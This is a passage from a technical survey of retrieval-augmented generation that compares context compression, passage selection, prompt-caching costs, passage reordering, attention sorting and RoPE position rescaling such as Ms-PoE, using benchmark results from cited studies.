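Suppose half of all prompts can shrink to a quarter of their length without harm, the other half always fail when shortened, and the budget is R = 0.5. The best multiplier in the formula is 4/3, which gives an error of 1/6. A compressor reaches this limit by shortening every easy prompt and a third of the difficult ones to a quarter. One that can't tell the two kinds apart has to shorten two thirds of each, and its error is 1/3. Nagle and colleagues found that existing methods fall far short of the limit and that using the question makes compression much more effective.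 The exact calculation is practical only for short prompts, because a text of n tokens has 2ⁿ possible selections. For longer texts, they searched only some of the selections.

### Choosing how many passages to keep

Keeping passages whole avoids damaging the text, but a system then needs a rule for how many to include. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, base the rule on the question alone. They trained a classifier to predict whether a question needs two, three or four facts, and the retriever fetches that many passages. The classifier was right 87.3% of the time across three datasets.

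By itself, fetching the predicted number of passages did worse than always fetching five on two of the three datasets. On MuSiQue, with a good reranker, Flan-T5-XL answered 17.7% of questions exactly right with five passages and 16.2% with the predicted number. The classifier's mistakes weren't the main cause, since with a plainer retriever even the correct number of passages scored 12.8%, against 14.1% for five. A two-fact question needs only two passages, but if the retriever ranks one of them fourth, stopping at two misses it.

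Accuracy on MuSiQue rose to 19.9% when the system retrieved five passages and Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, selected the predicted number of them. When Mistral Nemo also chose how many to keep, accuracy was 17.1%, lower than with a fixed five passages. The predicted number therefore helps, but only when something better than the retriever ranks the passages first.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces LDAR, which selects passages using only the retriever's similarity scores. A small network takes the scores of all passages and outputs a lower and an upper limit, and the system passes on every passage ranked between them. The band can be narrow when a few passages score far above the rest or wide when none stands out, and it can leave out the top of the ranking. In training, the reward depends only on whether the reading model's answer is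 correct. A variant that chose each passage separately ended up passing on nearly all of them, probably because it had too many combinations to explore.

The table gives average scores on LaRA, a set of questions about novels, financial statements and academic papers, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. The open models have 3 to 12 billion parameters. The closed models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

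| Context | Five open models | Four closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 passages | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Top 50 passages | 53.8 | 64.9 |
| Whole context | 43.7 | 70.0 |
| LDAR | 61.6 | 76.2 |

LDAR used about a quarter of the tokens for the open models and half for the closed ones, but Shim and colleagues trained it separately for each reading model and task. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, without more training, the closed models gained 3.8 and 2.0 points over the full context. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost a point on HotpotQA. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, LDAR kept 95% of the tokens on that dataset, which suggests that the model had little trouble with distractors.

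The reward can also encourage poor retrieval. In one LaRA task, the context never contains the answer, so refusing is always right. Training on this task taught the network to fetch nothing or to fetch irrelevant passages, so Shim and colleagues used it only for testing.

The Sieve, a filter from Won and colleagues, is the only one of the three that uses the text of the passages. A small classifier processes the question with all five retrieved passages and estimates whether misleading ones are mixed in with the evidence. Because it judges the set as a whole instead of adding passages one by one, it has no stopping point. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, the system rejects the set before the large model runs. It can then remove each passage in turn, run the classifier on the remaining four, and answer from a set that passes.

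On 113 rejected question sets from one version of Natural Questions, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%. The lower figure comes from leaving the rejection in place, so the comparison is with refusing to answer, not with answering from the original five passages. Removing one passage cleans a set only if it contains a single false one. If one passage names the Burj Khalifa as the tallest building and another names Taipei 101, removing either one ends the contradiction, so the classifier may have used other cues to find the false passage. These could include support from a third passage or the style of model-written text, and they may be weaker in real search results.

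### Who gains from compression

Researchers usually test a compressor with one or a few reading models. In *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) gave the same compressed text to 20 models. On 500 HotpotQA questions, RECOMP raised the average score from 33.0% to 40.4%. The weakest model gained 23.8 points and the strongest lost 0.2, which narrowed the gap between them from 31.8 points to 7.8.

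Compression turned 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 11.8% from right to wrong. The second group made up 35.7% of the answers that had been right. The net gain of about 7 points therefore came from changes to almost a third of the answers. Strong readers could probably already handle the distractors, so removing them helped little, while a deleted fact hurt these readers as much as it hurt weaker ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not test this explanation.

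The distortion matters to a team that keeps its compressor and is deciding whether to pay for a better model. Only 41.7% of the model pairs whose scores differed significantly with the original passages still differed significantly in the same direction after compression. In a test on MuSiQue, the model with the best F1 score among the top three changed from a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 to GPT-4.1 mini after compression. The size of the effect depends on the compressor. EXIT, which selects text without rewriting it, preserved 83.6% of the difference between the weakest and strongest readers on HotpotQA and raised the average by only 1.7 points. A set of generated summaries preserved 18.1% and raised the average by 13.6 points.

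If weak readers gain most, compression should help less as models improve, and results from a small test on newer models are consistent with this. Panthi and Abdelfattah compressed the top 20 search results for questions about past conversations, which raised scores by an average of 5.8 points across 15 readers. Four models added later gained 3.6 (Qwen3.6-27B), 1.6 (GLM-5.1), 0.2 (MiMo-v2.5) and −0.6 points (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). With about 500 questions, one point is about five answers, so only Qwen's gain is sizable.

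For 2026 models, compressing passages that a retriever has already chosen seems mainly to lower cost, with an average accuracy gain of about one point. The evidence comes from four models on one benchmark, and none of the four is among the strongest of late 2026. Selecting text from a very long context may still raise accuracy, as it did for the models Chroma tested in 2025 and, by smaller margins, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on some of LDAR's tests.

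### When compression costs more

The cost savings can also disappear when people ask several questions about the same documents. Services charge much less for cached text, but only if the new prompt begins with it. A compressor that uses the question loses that discount because its output changes with each question.

Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its release in September 2025 were $3 per million input tokens, $3.75 per million tokens written to the cache and $0.30 per million tokens read from it. The table shows the input cost of asking several questions about the same 50,000 tokens of documents. It excludes the cost of the questions, the answers and running the compressor.

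| Strategy | 1 question | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no cache | $0.15 | $0.75 | $3.00 |
| Full text, cached | $0.19 | $0.25 | $0.47 |
| 4x compression for each question | $0.04 | $0.19 | $0.75 |
| 40x compression for each question | $0.004 | $0.02 | $0.08 |
| 4x compression once, cached | $0.05 | $0.06 | $0.12 |

With 20 questions, compressing 4x for each one costs 59% more than caching the full text. In general, if c is the compression ratio and n the number of questions, compression costs more when

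$$\frac{n}{c} > 1.25 + 0.1\,(n-1)$$

Caching the full text becomes cheaper than compressing it separately for each question once there are eight questions at 4x compression, or three at 2x. At 10x or more it never becomes cheaper, because a tenth of the tokens at full price cost the same as all of them at the cached price. Compressors like EffComp therefore stay cheaper at their usual ratios, if the reading model can answer from so little text. Compressing once without the question and caching the result is cheaper than caching the full text for any number of questions, but it brings back the risk of deleting what a later question needs.

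The calculation assumes that the questions come in quick succession, since the standard cache entry expires after five minutes without use. If they arrive an hour apart, each one incurs the higher price of writing the cache, and compression is cheaper at any ratio. Caching also requires the same documents every time, as with a contract or a manual. A system that searches a large collection usually fetches different passages for each question, so its prompts share only the instruction at the start. If the compressed passages come after that instruction, compression doesn't lose any caching discount.

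## Reordering passages

Unlike compression, which reduces the text a model receives, reordering keeps every passage whole and changes only the sequence, so it can't delete an answer or garble a date. It can only undo accuracy losses that come from position, not those caused by length or distracting content, because all the text is still there.

Sorting passages takes almost no computation. But if people ask several questions about the same documents, reordering the documents for each question loses the caching discount, just as compressing them separately for each question does.

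Reordering passages makes sense only if accuracy depends on where the gold passage is placed, the developer knows which position gives the highest accuracy, and the program that scores the passages usually ranks the gold passage above the distractors.

### How much a good order can gain

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy clearly depended on position in 2023. In Jiang and colleagues' runs with twenty uncompressed passages, it scored 75.7% with the gold passage first, 57.3% with it fifth, 54.1% tenth, 55.4% fifteenth and 63.1% last. Suppose these are the only five places the gold passage can take. In random order, accuracy averages 61.1%. Now suppose a ranker puts the gold passage first for 60% of questions and in each of the other four places for 10%. Accuracy is then

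$$0.6 \times 75.7 + 0.1 \times (57.3 + 54.1 + 55.4 + 63.1) = 68.4$$

so the ranking is worth 7.3 points over random order. In general, if the ranker puts the gold passage first for a share p of questions and spreads the rest evenly, accuracy is about 57.5 + 18.2p. A perfect ranker reaches 75.7%. One that puts the gold passage first only a fifth of the time does no better than chance.

Putting the best passage at the wrong end of the list loses most of the benefit of reordering. If the developer reverses the list so that the best passage comes last, the ranker that was right 60% of the time yields 62.1%, one point above random order.

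Reordering can gain at most the difference in accuracy between the best and worst passage positions, and only if every gold passage would otherwise have been in the worst one. Large recent models have gaps of about 2 points, at least in tests with easy distractors. Iratni and colleagues found that, with five passages per question from MuSiQue, Flan-T5-XL answered 54.5% exactly right when the relevant passages came first, 53.9% when they were in the middle and 55.7% when they came last, a gap of 1.8 points. Putting the best passages last in their full system added 0.3 points on MuSiQue, 0.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and nothing on MultihopRAG.

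Larger gaps still occur in some vision-language models, which process images as well as text. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on questions about a picture. Each prompt contained the picture and ten passages, with distractors taken from the top results of a strong retriever. On one question set, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the gold passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and two question sets, scores were 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. The gap was still 10.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. Removing the picture didn't shrink the gap, so it comes from how these models process text.

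Even so, reordering the passages by rank did not improve on the default set-up, probably because a retriever normally puts the passage it scores highest first, which is the position these models favour. When the position gap is large, reordering still helps only if the current order is bad.

### The ordering schemes

The simplest schemes put the best passage first or last. Last place is next to the question in the usual prompt. A compromise is to put the best passages at both ends and the worst in the middle, as Jin and colleagues do. If the retriever ranks k passages, the passage of rank i goes to place

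$$\text{place}(i) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{i+1}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is odd} \\[2mm] k+1-\dfrac{i}{2} & \text{if } i \text{ is even} \end{cases}$$

LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has a similar function called LongContextReorder. LangChain's *How to reorder retrieved results to mitigate the "lost in the middle" effect* demonstrates it with ten passages. LlamaIndex, another toolkit, also alternates passages between the two ends of the context. The table gives the order of ten passages by rank, from start to end.

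| Scheme | Ranks, from first place to last |
|---|---|
| Best first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Best last | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Both ends, Jin and colleagues | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Both ends, LongContextReorder | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 |

The two both-ends schemes produce reverse orders here, but not always. LangChain's source code takes the passages from worst to best and adds them alternately to the front and the back of a new list, so the top passage ends up last when the number of passages is even and first when it is odd. Going from 19 passages to 20 would therefore move the top passage from first to last. That is a much worse position for a model like GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did 12.6 points better with the gold passage first than last, and the developer might not know why accuracy fell.

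*AutoRAG* (2024), a framework for tuning retrieval systems, includes a reordering variant that puts the most relevant passage at both the start and the end of the prompt. This works whether the model makes better use of passages at the start or at the end, but it makes the prompt one passage longer.

A different method selects passages by relevance but arranges them in their original document order. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) and *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) both use it. This suits a novel or a contract, where a later passage may depend on an earlier one, but it does not help with passages from unrelated articles, which have no common order to restore.

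Jin and colleagues compared their both-ends order with the retriever's own order, using Gemma-2-9B-Chat and Mistral-Nemo-12B on Natural Questions and PopQA. Reordering made almost no difference with few passages but consistently improved results with many. They suggest this is because longer lists have a larger middle section that models neglect, and contain more hard negatives, which reordering moves to the middle.

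Reordering helps when the retriever has already returned too many passages. As Jin and colleagues added passages from the stronger retriever, e5, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off or fell sharply in all four models they tested. With BM25, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. A developer whose system has passed its peak accuracy could also send fewer passages. The comparison with best-first order also doesn't show that the full scheme is needed, because the scheme moves the second-ranked passage next to the question, and simply putting the best passage last might have worked as well.

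### Which order suits which model

Yi and colleagues compared all of these orders, except the original document order, on ten models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each question came with five retrieved passages. They also tested their own method, AttnRank, which uses about 400 sample prompts to measure how much attention a model's shallowest layer gives to each position. It then arranges the passages so that higher-ranked ones go in positions that get more attention. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten models.

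| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6 | 32.8 |
| Best first | 42.6 | 32.9 |
| Best last | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Both ends | 42.9 | 32.1 |
| AttnRank | 44.7 | 34.7 |

Putting the best passages first, as most retrievers do, was no better than ordering them randomly. The both-ends scheme was slightly worse than random on one dataset. Putting the best passages last beat putting them first in 16 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset. No fixed rule suits every model, though, since InternLM3-8B scored 2.0 points higher on HotpotQA and 2.5 higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the best passages first.

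AttnRank gained about 2 points over random order on both datasets. It gained 1.2 points over the plain best-last order on HotpotQA and 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It was best or tied for best in only 13 of the 20 pairings, though Yi and colleagues describe its advantage as consistent. Measuring attention requires access to the model's weights, so a developer using an API would have to run the candidate orders on a few hundred questions instead.

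A search for the best order can't cover everything, because a system can choose both which passages to include and how to arrange them. Five candidates allow 325 ordered selections, and ten allow 9,864,100. Fan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Rank4Gen*, therefore tried six arrangement patterns and all the orders of the relevant passages alone, and had another model judge the answers of seven reading models. They used the results to train a ranker that takes a description of the reading model as input. Its F1 score was at most 2.08 points higher than that of the best competing set-selection method, and it improved the answers of most, but not all, reading models. Fan and colleagues found that the arrangement pattern mattered less than which model was answering, so the case for tailoring the order to the model is weaker than the case for tailoring the selection.

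The order of the distractors can matter too. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrieved five passages per question, under 1,000 tokens in all, and tested all 120 possible orders. Answers varied considerably even when the gold passage stayed first. A position gap measured by moving only the gold passage doesn't capture this variation, so the 2-point limit in the example applies to the gold passage's position, not to every rearrangement.

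A ranker can exploit that variation only if it can identify which order gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to give the same correct answer in every order. Averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, the share of responses containing the correct answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. Some of that gain may be unrelated to order, because the training also gave the models correct answers to questions they had missed in all 120 orders.

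### Sorting by the model's own attention

The schemes so far need a relevance score from outside the reading model. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, took the ranking from the model's attention instead. They found that a passage with the answer gets more attention on average than a distractor in the same place, even when the model then answers wrongly. Their algorithm has four steps:

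1. Give the model the passages and the question, and have it compute the first token of its answer.
2. For each passage, add up the attention from that token to the passage's tokens, over all layers and heads.
3. Sort the passages by this total, so that the one with the most attention comes last, next to the question.
4. Repeat these steps a set number of times, then generate the answer from the final order.

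Sorting the passages by attention once may not be enough, because a passage's total attention depends on its position as well as its relevance. As an invented example, suppose that the total is the passage's relevance multiplied by a position factor, and that the factors for five positions are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The gold passage has relevance 3 and comes first, and each distractor has relevance 1. The totals are then 3, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so sorting them in ascending order moves the gold passage only to fourth place. In the new order, the gold passage's total is 6 and the last distractor's is 4, so a second sort moves the gold passage to last place.

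If the distractor in last place had relevance 4, it would get 16 and stay there however many times the program sorted. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that the method may promote such hard distractors, but their test contained none. Its 990 questions were about details of invented people's lives, such as the birthplace of the economist Amalia Varela. The context contained that person's biography and up to about 180 others, so the name in the question was enough to identify the right one.

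On this test, attention sorting raised the accuracy of all the open models it was applied to, which were variants of Llama-2-7B with extended context windows. One variant, already trained to answer questions over long contexts, matched Claude-2 after sorting. Two others more than doubled their accuracy at 30,000 tokens and kept improving up to the fifth sort. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried keeping only the passages that received the most attention. This helped somewhat after one sort but added little after several, which suggests that most of the loss in accuracy on this easy test came from position.

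In *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026), Tang, Hu and colleagues tested whether correcting for position could replace the repeated sorts. Their method estimates the effect of position on attention from the prompt itself. It sets aside the passages with the most attention, which are probably relevant, and finds the typical attention of the remaining passages in each stretch of the context. It then subtracts this typical value from each passage's total attention, or divides the total by it. In the invented example, dividing gives 3 for the gold passage and 1 for each distractor, so one sort is enough.

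They used the same biographies, with contexts of about 28,000 tokens and 600 questions per model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No sorting | One sort | One sort with correction | Five sorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

For the first model, one sort was nearly as good as five. It moved the gold passage to an average position of 164.9 out of about 166, so the remaining 5% of wrong answers had little to do with position. For the second model, which is strongly biased towards the end of the context, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five, so the position factor was either hard to estimate or only part of the problem.

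Tang and colleagues chose the correction's settings using the same questions on which they report results, so the 55.8% is probably too high. The results for ordinary sorting don't depend on those settings. An automated research system called FARS had the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the human authors reviewed it and confirmed that the results came from executed code. Both models derive from Llama 2, released in 2023, and the distractors are as easy as in the original test. The results therefore confirm that attention sorting works where its premises hold, but provide little evidence about current models or real search results.

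The method also takes a lot of compute. Each sort requires the model to process the whole context again, so five sorts and an answer take six passes, or about 168,000 tokens for a 28,000-token context. A small reranker that scores the passages separately would use much less.

### Retrievers rank distractors high too

Attention sorting did well on the biographies because nothing competed with the gold passage for the top place. Real retrievers are less reliable. For questions that need several facts, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* reports that similarity search finds at least one needed chunk far more often than it finds all of them. Retrievers also rank hard negatives high, so moving the top passages to the positions the model favours moves the most misleading distractors there too.

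Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (*Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, 2025) tested this objection on 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used Amiraz and colleagues' distraction score, with the same threshold of 0.8 for a hard distractor. With a dense retriever and a reranker, 52.7% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top five passages, and 65.5% had one among the top ten. With BM25 alone, the figures were 37.1% and 50.5%, so better retrieval again brought in more harmful distractors.

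They then arranged the top five passages from the dense retriever and reranker in five orders: best first, best last, random, and two based on each model's behaviour in controlled tests. One of these two put the top-ranked passages where the model had made best use of a relevant passage, and the other put them where a distractor had misled it least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers, and the table gives the accuracy in percent.

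| Model | Best first | Best last | Random | Best use of relevant text | Least distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

The differences from random order were not statistically significant, with one exception. With ten passages, one order beat random by 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B with the dense retriever and no reranker. Cuconasu and colleagues treat this result as isolated, which is reasonable given how many comparisons they made.

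However, most systems put the best passage first, which is an easier baseline to beat than random order. Best first had the lowest score, or tied for it, in seven of the eight combinations of model and number of passages, and best last beat it by 1.3 points on average. This agrees with Yi and colleagues' results and suggests that developers who put the best passage first could gain a little by reversing the list. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) found a clearer benefit for Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy improved with the most relevant documents at either end. The benefit probably depends on how reliably a system can identify the relevant documents.

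The result for Llama-3.3-70B has a simpler explanation. The model answered 72.1% of the questions correctly from memory, averaged over the three datasets, so the passages added only 2 to 3 points in any order. A test on documents outside the model's training data would leave more room for passage order to affect accuracy and for distractors to reduce it.

In Cuconasu and colleagues' controlled runs with Qwen2.5-7B, when all four distractors were weak, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on the gold passage's position. Replacing the distractor in third place with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6.1 points, averaged over the three gold-passage positions that allow a full comparison. Moving the hard distractor to last place, where it misled the model most, lowered accuracy by another 1.2 points. Removing a hard distractor would thus raise accuracy about five times as much as moving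 it to a better position. This is consistent with MORSE, which found that the order of the compressed text barely affected the reading model's score.

Results from vision-language models are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-VL-32B took its answer from a distractor in 20.8% of cases when the gold passage came first and in 41.8% when it came last. The retriever had typically ranked that distractor first or second.

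Cuconasu and colleagues conclude that effort should go into better retrieval and into models that resist distraction. Jin and colleagues tried the second by fine-tuning three models on questions paired with retrieved passages, including hard negatives. As the number of passages grew, the fine-tuned models' accuracy varied less than that of the ordinary chat versions, and training them to point out the relevant passages before answering helped further. Gemma-2-9B did best at every number of passages when each training example contained about 40 passages, enough to fill the context window.

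## Rescaling positions with Ms-PoE and adjusting attention

Reordering and compression adapt the text to a model's position bias. A developer with access to the model's weights can try to weaken the bias itself by changing the position numbers that enter rotary position embedding (RoPE), editing attention or internal vectors while the model runs, or training the model further. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on 2023 and 2024 models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, whose performance depends much more on position than that of the leading models of 2026.

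### Dividing the position numbers

RoPE rotates a token's query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position m. Position rescaling replaces m with m/r, where r is a constant. Position affects the attention score only through the distance between two tokens, and rescaling divides that distance by r. With r = 2, the model treats a token 1,000 places back as if it were 500 places back.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, used rescaling to lengthen context windows. Meta's LLaMA models had trained on at most 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on a collection of books rose from 7.2 to more than 1,000, about what an untrained network would give. Position Interpolation stretches a window of L tokens to L′ tokens by changing every position to

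$$m' = m \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

so r is L′/L. For a window of 8,192 tokens r is 4, and position 8,000 becomes 2,000, a number the model met in training.

Rescaling alone left the 7B model with a perplexity of 16.1 at 8,192 tokens and 112 at 16,384. After 1,000 steps of further training, these fell to 6.95 and 6.83, both lower than the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens. Further training without rescaling worked far worse. After 10,000 steps, the model could find a hidden number over a distance of only 2,560 tokens, up from 2,048.

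The drawback is that most tokens now have fractional positions, such as 0.25 or 7.75, which never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues argue that the model can handle these positions because the cosine in RoPE is smooth. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, so if query and key start out aligned, it contributes 0.54 at a distance of 1 and −0.42 at a distance of 2. At 1.5 it contributes 0.07, about halfway between those values.

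However, rescaling also moves neighbouring tokens closer together. At r = 16, the same pair contributes 0.998 for the previous token instead of 0.54, so it barely distinguishes a token from its neighbour. This may be why the longest windows lowered scores on short texts the most. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a short paragraph, the 7B model scored 76.1% originally, 73.2% with its window extended to 8,192 tokens and 64.7% with 32,768. Chen and colleagues suspect that BoolQ depends on close attention to word order. On four other tests, the 32,768-token version lost 1.7 to 5.6 points.

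Later extension methods treat the pairs differently from one another. *PoSE* (2023) explains that *YaRN* (2023) combines two kinds of rescaling in proportions that vary from pair to pair. Chroma used YaRN on the Qwen models in its needle tests.

### From longer windows to the middle of the context

In *Found in the Middle*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether rescaling positions could help when the text already fits the context window. If attention decays with distance, bringing distant passages nearer should help the model use them. They first divided every position by the same ratio and tested Vicuna-7B on ten passages. Accuracy is in percent, by the gold passage's place among the ten.

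| Gold passage | r = 0.5 | r = 1 (unchanged) | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Middle | 51.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Last | 68.0 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| Average | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 58.0 |

A ratio of 0.5 pushes tokens apart and makes the model most accurate on information at the end of the context, while a ratio of 2.5 makes it most accurate on information at the start, as the decay account predicts. Because Zhang and colleagues changed only the ratio, this is some of the more direct evidence that RoPE affects accuracy by position. But using one ratio for the whole model improves accuracy by only a point on average, at r = 1.5.

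Multi-scale Positional Encoding (Ms-PoE) is based on the observation that attention heads differ. In some heads, attention from the prompt's last token followed the relevant passage when researchers moved it. Others attended mostly to the beginning and end of the prompt, wherever the passage was. Ms-PoE therefore rescales positions as little as possible for heads of the first type and more strongly for the rest.

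To rank the heads, Ms-PoE takes the attention weights $A_1, \dots, A_l$ that the last token of the prompt gives to all l tokens, and computes a position-awareness score, the share of tokens that get at least three times the average weight:

$$S_P = \frac{1}{l}\,\Big|\{\, i : A_i \ge 3\bar{A} \,\}\Big|$$

In a prompt of 3,000 tokens the average weight is 1/3,000, so a token counts if its weight is at least 1/1,000. If one head has 60 such tokens and another has 6, their scores are 0.02 and 0.002, and the second head gets the larger ratio. The score doesn't measure relevance, so a head that spreads its attention over the wrong passage can score as high as one that attends to the right passage.

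In each layer, the program sorts the heads from the highest score to the lowest and gives the i-th head the ratio

$$r_i = 1.2 + (i-1)\,\frac{1.8-1.2}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of heads. With 32 heads, the ratio rises by about 0.019 from one head to the next. Position 3,000 becomes 2,500 for the first head and about 1,667 for the last. The program sets the ratios once, while the model processes the prompt, and keeps them while it writes the answer.

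Suppose one passage is 300 tokens before the question, another is 1,500 tokens before it, and both keys are aligned with the query before rotation. A pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.001 radians per token contributes 0.96 for the near passage and 0.07 for the far one, a difference of 0.88. The difference falls to 0.65 in the head with r = 1.2 and to 0.31 in the head with r = 1.8. Rescaling narrows the advantage of nearby text in this example, but it could widen it for a pair whose query and key start at a different angle.

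### Results on 2023 models

The main test used 500 questions, each with ten passages, one of which contained the answer. The table shows Vicuna-7B's accuracy in percent. The second row uses a ratio of 1.5, the mean of the Ms-PoE ratios, for every attention head.

| Method | 1st | 3rd | 5th | 7th | 10th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 58.4 | 64.8 | 61.1 |
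| Same ratio for all heads | 65.2 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Ms-PoE | 65.6 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 67.2 | 65.0 |

On the ten passages, Ms-PoE raised accuracy at every position and narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions from 7.4 points to 4.2. Accuracy rose much more on key lookup, where Vicuna-7B's average with 50 random key-value pairs went from 36.2% to 80.0%. Using a single ratio for all heads reached 67.6%, so about 70% of that gain came from rescaling and the rest from giving each head its own ratio. On the ten passages, the proportions were reversed, with most of the gain coming from the separate ratios.

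On ZeroSCROLLS, the average scores of six models rose by 0.6 to 3.8 points. Most of the improvement came from answering questions about research papers and putting shuffled passages in order, and little came from summaries. Two printed gains for Vicuna-7B don't match the scores beside them. The gain on the research-paper questions is printed as 13.4 points, but the scores rose from 24.3 to 34.7, a gain of 10.4. The gain on one summary task is printed as 1.8, but the scores rose from 13.7 to 14.5, a gain of 0.8. The averages agree with the scores, so these errors don't affect the overall result.

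The evidence for ranking the heads comes from an experiment that used the same ratios, from 1.2 to 1.8, throughout and changed only which head got which ratio. The averages here cover the first, middle and last positions.

| How the ratios are assigned | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 62.1 |
| At random | 61.7 |
| In the heads' original order | 57.8 |
| By how evenly attention is spread (entropy) | 62.3 |
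| By position-awareness score | 65.3 |

Only the position-awareness score clearly beat the unchanged model, and it did so at all three positions. However, its 3.2-point gain is smaller than the 3.9-point difference between assigning ratios to heads at random and assigning them in the order the network stores the heads. That order is arbitrary, so using it amounts to another random assignment.

The sample sizes also seem to differ. A score from 500 questions is always a multiple of 0.2%, but the random assignment scored 64.5% with the gold passage first, which would be 322.5 correct answers. Most of the rejected variants have scores ending in .0 or .5, as 200 questions would give. At that sample size, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

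The range of ratios matters too. Ranges of 1 to 2 and 0.8 to 2.2 have the same mean as 1.2 to 1.8 but gave 60.3% and 60.2%, below the unchanged model. Zhang and colleagues selected 1.2 to 1.8 on the same question-answering task and model for which they report their main gain, then used that range for all the others. Because moving the ends of the range by 0.2 lowers the result by five points, the range probably needs tuning again for each model.

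### Retests on other models

Two other groups have tested Ms-PoE as a baseline for their own methods, so each had some reason to want it to do worse. *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ms-PoE's gains held up for Vicuna-7B but nearly vanished for two other models. Qwen2.5-7B received 20 passages instead of 10 because its context window is much longer than those of the other two models.

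| Model | Average, unchanged | Average, Ms-PoE | Gap, unchanged | Gap, Ms-PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 59.9 | 63.5 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| StableBeluga-7B | 62.8 | 63.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 63.2 | 10.8 | 9.2 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.4% with the gold passage first, 6.4 points above its average, so it still had room to improve. Ms-PoE raised the average by 0.2 points.

Ms-PoE also improved key lookup much less in the retest. Vicuna-7B with 50 pairs scored 83.3% with Ms-PoE, close to the original 80.0%, but the unchanged model scored about 80%, compared with 36.2% in the original test. The gain therefore fell from 44 points to 3 or 4. The two set-ups probably differ in the prompt or the model version. Key lookup is very sensitive to such differences, as Liu and colleagues found when they repeated the key before the list, a fix that needs no access to the weights.

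Lv and colleagues' own method gives each layer one ratio, shared by all its heads. Ten candidate ratios and 32 layers would give 10³² combinations, too many to test, so they set the ratios with a smooth curve over the layers, defined by four control points. A genetic algorithm adjusts the points by testing candidates on about 200 examples. The search takes three to four hours on four data-center GPUs, and the ratios then stay fixed.

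With ten passages, the result for Vicuna-7B was 63.6%, hardly better than Ms-PoE. For StableBeluga-7B the reported average is 64.5%, but the five scores behind it average 63.8%, so the lead over Ms-PoE is 0.8 points instead of 1.5. The lead was larger on key lookup with Vicuna-7B, at 92.1% against 83.3%.

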